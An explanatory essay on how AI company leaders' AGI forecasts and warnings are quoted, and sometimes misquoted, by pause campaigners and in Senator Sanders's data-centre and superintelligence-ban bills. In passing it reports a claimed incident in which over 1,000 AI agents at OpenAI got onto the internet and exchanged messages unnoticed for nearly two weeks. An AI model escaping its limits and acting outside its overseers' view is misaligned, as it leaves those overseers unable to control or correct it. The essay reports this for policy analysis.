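# AI executives' AGI forecasts as an argument for pausing AI

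## What the executives have forecast and what pause campaigners ask for

The heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said for several years that machines able to do most human mental work are close. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three have also warned that such machines could do enormous harm. Campaigners who want governments to halt development of these machines quote them on both points, arguing that nobody is better placed to know. Sceptics reply that the executives have the most to gain commercially from such claims.

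Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A pause halts development of AI above some level of capability, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Pacing, the word executives came to prefer in 2026, means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without halting development. The executives do not keep to these definitions, especially for AGI, so each forecast below includes the milestone its speaker used.

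### The forecasts and where they come from

Some of the forecasts are in the forecasters' own writing. Altman gave his in *Reflections* (2025), a post on his personal blog. Researchers at Google DeepMind published theirs in a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). Amodei has written his down at least twice, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (mid-2026). Hassabis spoke on stage at Davos in January 2026, and the World Economic Forum has published the recording with a machine-generated transcript.

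The most recent statements were relayed by reporters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke at a press briefing on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026) covered it for Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Hassabis gave his latest forecast to the Wall Street Journal in October, and Kanchwala (2026) relayed it for India's Free Press Journal in *'It's Soon'*.

| Date | Speaker | Milestone, in the speaker's sense | When | Record |
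|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | No date; OpenAI is "confident" it knows how to build it | Altman, own blog |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind researchers | "Exceptional AGI": level with the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Plausible by 2030 | The company's safety paper |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A system with all the cognitive capabilities people have | 50% by the end of the decade | World Economic Forum, recording and transcript |
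| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to work alone for weeks | Perhaps 1–2 years, perhaps considerably longer | Amodei, own essay |
| Mid-2026 | Dario Amodei | Powerful AI, as above | Likely if scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer" | Amodei, own essay |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AGI, with users left to decide whether the new model qualifies | Already here, in his personal view | Fried, from a press briefing |
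| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Kanchwala, from a newspaper profile |

Altman's row has no date because his post gives none, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. The date people attribute to him comes from an interview with Bloomberg's Josh Tyrangiel, published at about the same time as the post, in which he said AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029. He later told CNBC, in August 2025, that AGI was not a very useful term, and in early September 2026 he reportedly called it an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The source for that quotation is *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a personal blog whose author account is labeled a bot. The quotation is consistent with what he told CNBC, but the post is weak evidence for his exact words.

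Press reports tend to drop the qualifiers from Amodei's forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying in his January essay that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two ...". He had written that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and in the same sentence that it could be considerably further out. Further on, he restated the essay's premise as a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. Four days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported from Davos that he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. According to the transcript, he guessed that models "might be six to 12 months away" from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do. His original statements are still startling from a chief executive, but they are weaker than the reported versions and are a better basis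 for an argument.

At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage and explained why their dates differed. Amodei expects a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next models, which are better at both, accelerating development. He said some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He acknowledged that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, since factories still have to make the chips and training a model takes time. He thought the process might take a few years, but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

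Hassabis thought that coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the answer, whereas checking an answer in chemistry or physics may require an experiment. He also thought that AI could not yet come up with a good question or theory, which he called the highest level of scientific creativity, and that one or two ingredients might be missing. He thought it remained to be seen whether the loop could close without a human in it.

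By October Hassabis had moved towards Amodei's forecast. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), published by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), traces the change. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, though he named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take one at most. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer" and gave a range of two to three years, which would mean about 2028 or 2029. Other outlets cite different earlier figures, and Kanchwala treats the exact path as disputed, but the January figure is on a recording and his forecast has clearly shortened since then.

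### Why the dates are hard to compare

In September 2026 Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Seven weeks later Hassabis said that AGI was two to three years off. Both men know the state of the technology about as well as anyone, and they can both be right because they mean different things by "AGI".

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI began as a term in technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. OpenAI alone has used several definitions. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presented alongside Brockman's claim. Elsewhere, the company has described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". According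 to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, defined AGI as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits, at which point Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology. Declaring AGI would therefore have greatly benefited OpenAI financially at Microsoft's expense.

By September 2026, no contract depended on the term "AGI" any longer. When pressed on whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took his remarks as proof that the term had become marketing. That is a fair reading of the briefing. It implies that nobody could check the claim "we have reached AGI" any longer, but not that the model was unimpressive.

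Hassabis has kept a stricter standard, under which AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have. He has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system might do most of the world's office work, and so satisfy OpenAI's charter, but still fail this test.

Amodei avoids the term "AGI" and writes of "powerful AI" instead. He defines it as a model that can outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks with little supervision. It must also be able to control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, and the hardware that trained it must be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses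 in a datacenter". By the definitions given above, this is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so his forecast of one to two years is bolder than the same forecast would be from Hassabis. He also expects many of the social effects to trail the technology by a few years, which explains why he forecasts AI "more capable than everyone" in as little as one to two years but allows up to five for the disruption of half of entry-level office jobs.

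The forecasts also differ in form. Google DeepMind's researchers commit to very little by calling AGI "plausible by 2030". An even chance by 2030 is a probability, and it means AGI is as likely to arrive after that date as before it. "Two to three years" has no probability attached. News reports and campaign material often put these forecasts on one timeline, which makes the speakers appear to agree when they do not.

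### Forecasts, warnings and promises

Campaigners often don't separate executives' forecasts from their other statements about the future of AI. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, keeps a long web page of quotations from industry leaders that lists forecasts, warnings and half-promises under the same names without sorting them by type.

A timeline statement is a claim about when AGI, superintelligence or something like them will arrive. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in January 2025 that there was "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". Hassabis, at the same company, was giving even odds for a date about two years later. A near date can help a company raise money and hire. It also helps campaigners by giving lawmakers a reason to act now. The speaker risks some credibility if the date passes, but by then the company will already have any money the forecast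 helped it raise.

Risk statements concern how likely or how severe the harm would be. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Two years earlier he had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25%. Neither figure comes with a date, and neither is an estimate of human extinction, though readers may well take it for one. Such statements can scare off customers and invite regulation, so on their face they hurt the speaker more than forecasts do. They can also help the speaker's company, because a company that presents itself as the careful one gains when people worry about carelessness, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals most.

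A conditional pledge is a statement that a company would slow down or stop if some condition held. In May 2024 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who still worked there, said that if AGI came much sooner than expected, "we might want to slow down a little bit on training and deployment". OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a firmer pledge that if a safety-minded rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Such a pledge earns the company goodwill immediately and gives campaigners something to hold it to, but the company doesn't have to do anything until the condition holds. Keeping the pledge could then hurt the company badly, because it would lose ground to rivals that didn't slow down.

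One exchange can contain more than one kind of statement. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk in March 2025 how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity, Musk said 20%, maybe 10%, and when Cruz asked about the timeframe, he said five to ten years. The kinds are still worth separating because they support different parts of an argument for a pause. A forecast of AGI by 2028 is no reason to stop unless AGI is dangerous, and Hassabis, who made such a forecast, looks forward to working with his system on the next level of physics. Similarly, a one-in-four chance of disaster is no reason to stop this year if the disaster could not happen before 2060. The pledges bear on whether a halt is feasible once somebody has shown that it is desirable.

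### What the campaigners want

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised an open letter that became the best-known early demand for a pause. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They wanted the time used to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, who founded his own AI company that year, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

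No leading laboratory paused, but the signatories had already used a developer's own words to argue for a pause. They quoted a passage OpenAI had published a month earlier, saying that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used to create new models. The signatories agreed and said that point had arrived.

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands later that spring, dropped the six-month limit. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. ControlAI focuses on superintelligence and works mainly by lobbying legislators. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by ControlAI staff and others, proposes that governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

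In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, which was one sentence long. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind today's AI, signed it, as did Bengio. The appeal has no time limit and no threshold of computing power.

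In mid-2026, Amodei proposed much less than pause campaigners ask for. He called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release, modeled on aircraft safety rules. Under such rules, a company could keep building more capable models as long as it did not release the dangerous ones. He said that much stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon.

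Some of the campaigners' demands depend more on the executives' dates than others. A six-month pause in 2023 made sense only if dangerous systems might follow soon after GPT-4. A ban that lasts until scientists agree depends less on timing, because if superintelligence is fifty years away, the ban forbids nothing that anyone is about to do, and its supporters lose little by having been early. They need the forecasts chiefly to persuade lawmakers to take up the ban now. For that purpose, the forecasts have to be about the kind of system the ban would cover, and often they are not. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, for example, is for a system with human abilities, which would remain legal under the October 2025 statement.

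## How campaigners quote the executives

Campaigners sometimes quote an AI executive as an authority, arguing that the public should believe the builders about where the technology is going because they know it best. At other times they present the quote as an admission, arguing that the danger is hard to dismiss if even someone who profits from AI concedes it. They may also use the quote to attack the legitimacy of AGI development by showing how few people are deciding something that affects everyone.

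The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which does not campaign for a pause, makes a brief appeal to authority in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and the most knowledge of the technology. The charity also acknowledges that these people are selected for being bullish on AI and have money to raise. PauseAI makes a simpler appeal in its *Flyering Guide*, which suggests that volunteers tell passers-by the aim is to close the gap between what experts say about AI and what most people know.

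ControlAI's landing page *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* lists the three most-cited AI researchers among the signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction risk, followed by "even the CEOs of the leading AI companies". It cites the researchers as experts, while "even" presents the chief executives' signatures as a reluctant admission. In a list of questions for AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asks "Is it democratic?" and how advanced AI can be compatible with democracy "given the level of power you ascribe to these systems". The institute accepts the companies' description of their product and uses it to question the product's democratic legitimacy.

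Not all of these uses depend on the executives being right. An appeal to authority fails if they are exaggerating. An admission is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, so a warning makes a better admission than a forecast that helps to raise money. The complaint about legitimacy applies even if AGI is decades away, because it concerns what the companies are trying to build and who gave them permission.

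### Warnings from executives, dates from other people

ControlAI and PauseAI quote executives mainly for their warnings. Altman has eight entries on ControlAI's long page of dated quotations, but he mentions timing in only one, from June 2025, where he says humanity "is close to building digital superintelligence". The page quotes no AGI date from Amodei or Hassabis, though both have given several. The main exception is Musk, whom ControlAI quotes as confident that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, alongside his estimates of the chance of annihilation.

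*Extinction from AI*, a shorter ControlAI campaign page, separates warnings from forecasts. The section on danger cites Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. The section headed "How much time do we have?" cites Hinton, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and one serving executive, Amodei. He expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Amodei was more cautious in his January 2026 essay.

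ControlAI gives no dates on this shorter page, which matters most for Altman. The page puts two of his sentences together, one calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and the other describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". He wrote the first in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, and the second in June 2025, but without the dates a reader will take them for a single train of thought. The two Amodei quotations on the page date from 2017 and 2023.

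Altman's views might easily have changed in ten years. *Experts are highly concerned*, an explainer for newcomers, dates his old warnings and adds that he has said less about the dangers recently, so it is unclear how worried he is now. ControlAI has good evidence that he is still worried, but it is on the group's other page. When asked in October 2025 whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to humanity's existence, Altman said "Yes." The undated pair therefore seems fair to his later view, though that answer would have been better evidence than the 2015 sentence.

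ControlAI also turns the 2023 statement from a claim about what governments should prioritise into a claim about the size of the risk. The signatories wanted preventing extinction from AI to be "a global priority", along with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI's headline is that AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". Somebody who put the chance of extinction at 1% could have signed the statement without accepting the headline.

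PauseAI relies on executives' forecasts even less. One of its leaflets mentions chief executives only as signatories of the same 2023 statement, after a list of professors and prize winners, and PauseAI concedes there that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and other notable figures disagree. The leaflet attributes the warning to the heads of "every major AI company", which is generous, since the Future of Life Institute's sheet names three, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On timing, PauseAI argues that nobody can be sure AI won't exceed all humans very soon.

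PauseAI's page on *Timelines to AGI* follows the same pattern, and its argument doesn't depend on trusting a company. It cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave even odds of a weak form of AGI by 2027, along with Bengio, whose range is 2028 to 2043, and Hinton, whose range is 2028 to 2053. It warns that past predictions by AI experts proved too optimistic.

At protests, PauseAI has preferred to hold executives to their promises. When it demonstrated outside OpenAI in February 2024, it reminded supporters that "even Sam Altman himself" had said people should hit the brakes if AI models were improving in ways nobody fully understood. Altman's pledge was conditional, and PauseAI was in effect arguing that the condition had already been met. It has since organised a protest against Google DeepMind over what it calls broken promises.

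PauseAI has been less careful with one of Altman's best-known lines. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb his San Francisco home, and reporters began questioning groups that oppose AI development, as Goldman (2026) described in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI condemned the violence in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* and promised to be evidence-based. In the same post it quoted Altman as saying, "If we get this wrong, it could be lights out for all of us." ControlAI's dated page has the remark from January 2023, when Altman said that the "bad case" is "like lights out for all of us", without the words about getting it wrong. Unless he repeated himself elsewhere, PauseAI put a paraphrase with much the same meaning inside quotation marks and left out that the remark was three years old.

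Stop AI, a separate group that wants a permanent ban on AGI, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly risking everyone's lives". It lists the same remark under the heading "Crazy Sam Altman quotes", but quotes only the words Altman used and gives the video timestamp.

### Sanders in the Senate

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, brought the executives' words into Congress in a speech on 25 February 2026, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. He argued that the richest people in the country are driving AI to increase their wealth and power, and then invited the Senate to hear from the technology's owners and leaders "in their own words".

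Sanders quoted Musk saying that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Bill Gates saying that humans "won't be needed for most things". He then quoted Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Amodei. He mentioned reports that Jeff Bezos plans to replace at least 600,000 Amazon workers with robots, and finished with OpenAI's charter. "Are they exaggerating?" he asked. "May they be wrong about this or that detail? Perhaps." He thought senators should still listen carefully.

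That is a weak answer, and Sanders had made the question harder for himself. A few minutes earlier he had told the Senate that these people were in it for the money, which is the usual reason for suspecting them of overselling. But he had also offered better evidence than their word, urging senators to look at what the companies were doing as well as what they were saying. By his figures, four of them would spend about $670 billion on data centers that year. Companies can waste that much money, but they are unlikely to spend it on a prediction they regard as only a slogan.

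Almost all of Sanders's quotations from executives concern jobs. He quoted none of them on the possibility that humans could lose control of AI, relying instead on Hinton and on researchers he had met in California. The warning about survival therefore came mostly from people who do not sell AI. A listener could easily confuse it with the executives' forecasts about jobs, since Sanders opened by calling superintelligence an existential threat and quoted the executives before he turned to loss of control.

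Only one of the quotations forecasts anything like AGI. Sanders said recent breakthroughs had made it clear to Amodei that AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" in only a few years. Amodei's original sentence began "If the exponential continues—which is not certain", and said that in that case it could not possibly be more than a few years. Sanders left out the doubt, but he also left out Amodei's insistence that it could not possibly take longer. In a passage of the same essay headed "Acknowledge uncertainty", Amodei writes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines.

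Sanders's version of Suleyman's prediction differs from the original in a way that matters more to Sanders's argument about jobs. Sanders said Suleyman had predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes more fully what Suleyman told the Financial Times that month. He listed lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people, and said that "most of those tasks" would be automated in that time. Fortune (2026) also reported the prediction as one about tasks.

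A job can survive the loss of most of its tasks. In the essay that Sanders quotes, Amodei explains that when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times more of the remaining 10%, and their wages and even their numbers may rise for a while. He does not expect this to protect workers from AI for long. Still, a forecast that software will do most office tasks by the middle of 2027 differs from a forecast that machines will have taken over most office work by then. Sanders also left out the part of Suleyman's answer that comes closest to an AGI forecast, in which Suleyman expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks".

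Sanders told the Senate that, according to Hassabis, the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Hassabis had said "maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. Sanders can hardly be faulted for omitting "maybe", because Hassabis also left it out four months after the speech, in remarks published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). But Sanders then multiplied the two numbers and concluded that AI would have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Ten times the effect in a tenth of the time makes the pace of change 100 times greater, but the total effect is still only ten times greater.

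Senator Sanders quoted OpenAI's charter accurately but incompletely. He read out its definition of AGI and presented building such systems as the company's mission. In the charter, OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Even someone who considers that phrase empty can think Sanders should have included it.

### From speech to findings

Sanders ended the speech by announcing a bill to stop the construction of data centers, and he had it ready in March. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) turns the quotations into findings, the statements of fact that often open American bills. If the bill passed, Congress would formally find that industry leaders "have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI.

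The first finding has ten entries, each under a person's name, and Sanders gives the net worth of five of these people. Musk heads the list at $826.6 billion. The figures belong to the argument about legitimacy, since a person's wealth is not evidence of whether their forecast is right. They may also strengthen the admission by showing how much the speaker has at stake in AI.

Few of the ten entries are warnings of catastrophe, and none includes a date for AGI. Six are wholly or partly about jobs, including a prediction by Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. The entry for Hassabis is the line about the Industrial Revolution, which in itself is neither good news nor bad. Zuckerberg is not quoted and is on the list because Meta is building a very large data center in Louisiana. The only probability of extinction, 10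 to 20%, comes from Hinton, who does not run a company.

Sanders joins two of Musk's remarks with an "and", one saying that AI and robots will replace all jobs and the other comparing AI to "summoning the demon". The finding gives no date for either, though Musk made the second in October 2014, before OpenAI existed and long before he had an AI company of his own. Sanders also shortened Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. The draft puts a full stop before the rest of Amodei's sentence, "even as it accelerates economic growth and scientific progress". The jobs forecast is unchanged, but without that clause a warning about job losses during a boom reads as a warning of decline.

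A second finding from Sanders is that the heads of the major companies "have called for regulation and reasonable pauses". Most entries here give a year, which makes them easier to check. But "called for" is too strong, because the pledges are conditional. Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too, and Amodei had said he would favour trying to slow down on similar terms. Sanders includes the condition in each entry but omits it from the summary above them.

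The bill itself depends very little on AGI arriving soon. It would halt work on new AI data centers, and upgrades to existing ones, until Congress passed laws on product safety, the sharing of AI's profits, electricity bills and the environment. Job losses from ordinary automation could justify much of that. Companies could still train more capable models in their existing data centers, so the bill would hinder AI development without pausing it.

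### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Sanders moved to a true pause. With Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, he proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office, Sanders says that company leaders publicly admit they "do not fully understand the technology" and are losing control of it. The release does not cite any executive's forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. It supports Sanders's claim with incidents, including one in July in which, according to his office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and sent one another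 tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause under certain conditions, and accuses all three of failing to back them up.

A company's admission that it lost control of an AI system in a specific incident is much stronger evidence than a chief executive's guess about 2028. Others can investigate the incident, and no company gains customers by having one. Such an incident shows that present systems are hard to control, though not that superintelligence is near. That may be enough to support the proposed pause, since it would apply to the most advanced systems whatever they turn out to be.

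The executives' forecast dates bear on the ban more directly than its sponsors point out. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI. The ban would therefore outlaw the system that Hassabis expects in two to three years, which the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 appeal would not cover. If Brockman is right that OpenAI already has AGI, the ban might cover a product that is already on sale.

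Sanders and Casar also have supporters inside the AI companies who, unlike the executives, agree with their conclusion. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two employees of frontier companies who support the bill: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Neither man has a chief executive's overview of the business, but campaigners can quote them in support of a ban without overstating their position.

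### "Meta chief warns"

Campaigners took up Alexandr Wang's essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" faster than any other executive statement. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted it on X on 22 November 2026, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The next day the progressive news site Common Dreams ran *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), with a headline that attributed the warning to the "Meta Chief". Many readers would take that to mean Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company and whose published views are close to the opposite.

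Wang is one of the few executives to combine a forecast and a warning in one argument. According to Kanchwala's summary in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (2026), he thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, leaving specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He expects AI to automate AI research. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps improving itself without limits, or over a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He also criticises colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable.

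Politicians responded within hours. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona and a co-sponsor of the ban, asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated them. She wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Senator Cory Booker asked for less, calling on Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement", according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*.

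Booker was closer to what Wang had written. Wang had asked the industry to depart "meaningfully" from its default path, but he had not asked anyone to halt. When the former White House speechwriter Jon Favreau urged elected officials to stop the companies, Wang replied that his warning was not unique and that he was proud of Meta's work on safety. He added that Zuckerberg had called on every company to devote most of its computing power to serving people rather than to self-improving AI. Ansari could fairly cite Wang on the danger and how near it was, but she drew the conclusion about a pause herself.

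Campaigners who confuse Wang with Zuckerberg would wrongly count Zuckerberg as a convert. In September he had distanced Meta from calls for a coordinated slowdown, saying that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). In an August essay he had complained that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom" and said he did not understand why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, "would rush to build that future".

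## The dilemma, premise by premise

Zuckerberg could not see why people who expected AI to do so much damage would hurry to build it. One possible answer is that they do not really expect it. Critics of the AI companies have built a dilemma out of these two thoughts. It has three premises:

1. Executives' forecasts that AGI is near are either hype or sincere.
2. If they are hype, they give the public no reason for urgency.
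3. If they are sincere, the executives are reckless, because they are building something they believe to be both near and possibly catastrophic.

Sceptics mostly rely on premise 2. "Don't listen to CEOs," Yann LeCun told Axios in May 2026, arguing that they gain from making their products seem powerful. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that he was talking about Amodei's forecasts of job losses. Campaigners argue that the companies need outside control whichever branch is true. Executives deny premise 3. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that they increasingly describe a race that no company can safely slow alone. They want governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

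### Newport's version and LeCun's

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, published the clearest statement of the dilemma in the New York Times in June 2026. The West Coast Stat Views post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) reprints much of it. Newport was responding to an Anthropic report on AI systems that might design their own successors. As he read it, Anthropic wanted the world to slow AI down if possible, but would continue at full speed as long as the least cautious developers did.

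Newport called this sort of warning "doom trolling" and saw "really only two options" for what the companies intended by it. They might believe their systems could well cause a disaster, in which case, he argued, they should stop at once and lobby as hard as they can to make their rivals stop, and any other reaction would be "monstrous". Or they might not be very worried, and be frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, which he thought "equally monstrous".

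LeCun's version is shorter and ruder, and concerns only Amodei. In 2025, when LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, someone on Threads asked him whether Amodei was an AI doomer, an AI hyper or both. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who "keeps working on 'AGI'", and gave two possible explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reproduces the post as a screenshot. LeCun also called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

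Dishonesty corresponds to the hype branch of the dilemma and moral corruption to the recklessness branch. Newport's two options leave out delusion, in which Amodei means every word and is wrong. LeCun was hardly a neutral judge, since he worked for a competitor and was promoting a different approach to AI. A few months later, The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quoted only "intellectually dishonest" from his remark, which makes it sound as though he had accused Amodei only of hype.

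By September 2026 the dilemma was familiar. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

All of these versions are about warnings rather than dates. Premise 3 depends on both, because an executive who expected AGI in 2028 but thought it harmless would not be reckless to build it.

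### Sincere people can still mislead

Executives can hype AI and still be sincere, though Premise 1 treats hype and sincerity as alternatives. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. He also thought they were desperate because they were a few years from building something that scared them. The transcript is on openparliament.ca.

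Motivated reasoning makes the line even harder to draw. People engaged in it find the evidence for a convenient conclusion more persuasive than they would if the conclusion were inconvenient, and so come to believe it honestly. The head of an AI company has many incentives to believe that AGI is close, starting with the value of his shares. There is also a selection effect. As a reader commented on the worldspiritsockpuppet post *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, people who think AI will be a very big deal are more likely to found an AI company. The forecasts could therefore be too early even if the executives are sincere.

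An executive can also be honest about one thing and not another. Suppose a chief executive privately thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and expects AGI around 2040. In public, he gives the same one-in-ten risk but predicts AGI in 2029. His warning is sincere but his date is hype, so he belongs on both branches of the dilemma. It would be a mistake to dismiss his warning because he exaggerated the date, or to accept the date because he is evidently afraid.

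Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart. Private messages and sworn testimony can be good evidence of what someone believes, but people who have only the public statements are mostly guessing. *AGI Hype*, an essay on how the industry benefits when policymakers focus on existential risk, goes too far when it concludes that nobody can present evidence of the executives' intentions. Newport left the question open in June, and by September he had decided that the companies were largely sincere.

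This uncertainty matters more for some decisions than for others. The table below shows the value of a pause for each combination of the executive's sincerity and the accuracy of his forecast. The values are based on the assumption that AGI would be dangerous without more safety work. If that is false, a pause is worth little in every case.

| | AGI is near, as he forecast | AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
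| He believes his forecast | A pause is worth a great deal. It buys time for safety work just before people need it, and he may help to arrange it. | A pause buys little protection from AGI and delays useful products. It may prevent accidents that come from rushing. |
| He does not believe it | A pause is worth just as much. It is harder to get, because he sees no need for it, and his company has probably prepared less. | A pause buys little protection from AGI. Laws against misleading investors and customers would fit the problem better. |

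The value of a pause changes a lot between the columns and only slightly between the rows, but the dilemma concerns only the rows. Some campaigners make the same point about danger. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* states, "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." The page, part of the website for a book that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, recommends studying how very capable machines would behave rather than the executives' schemes.

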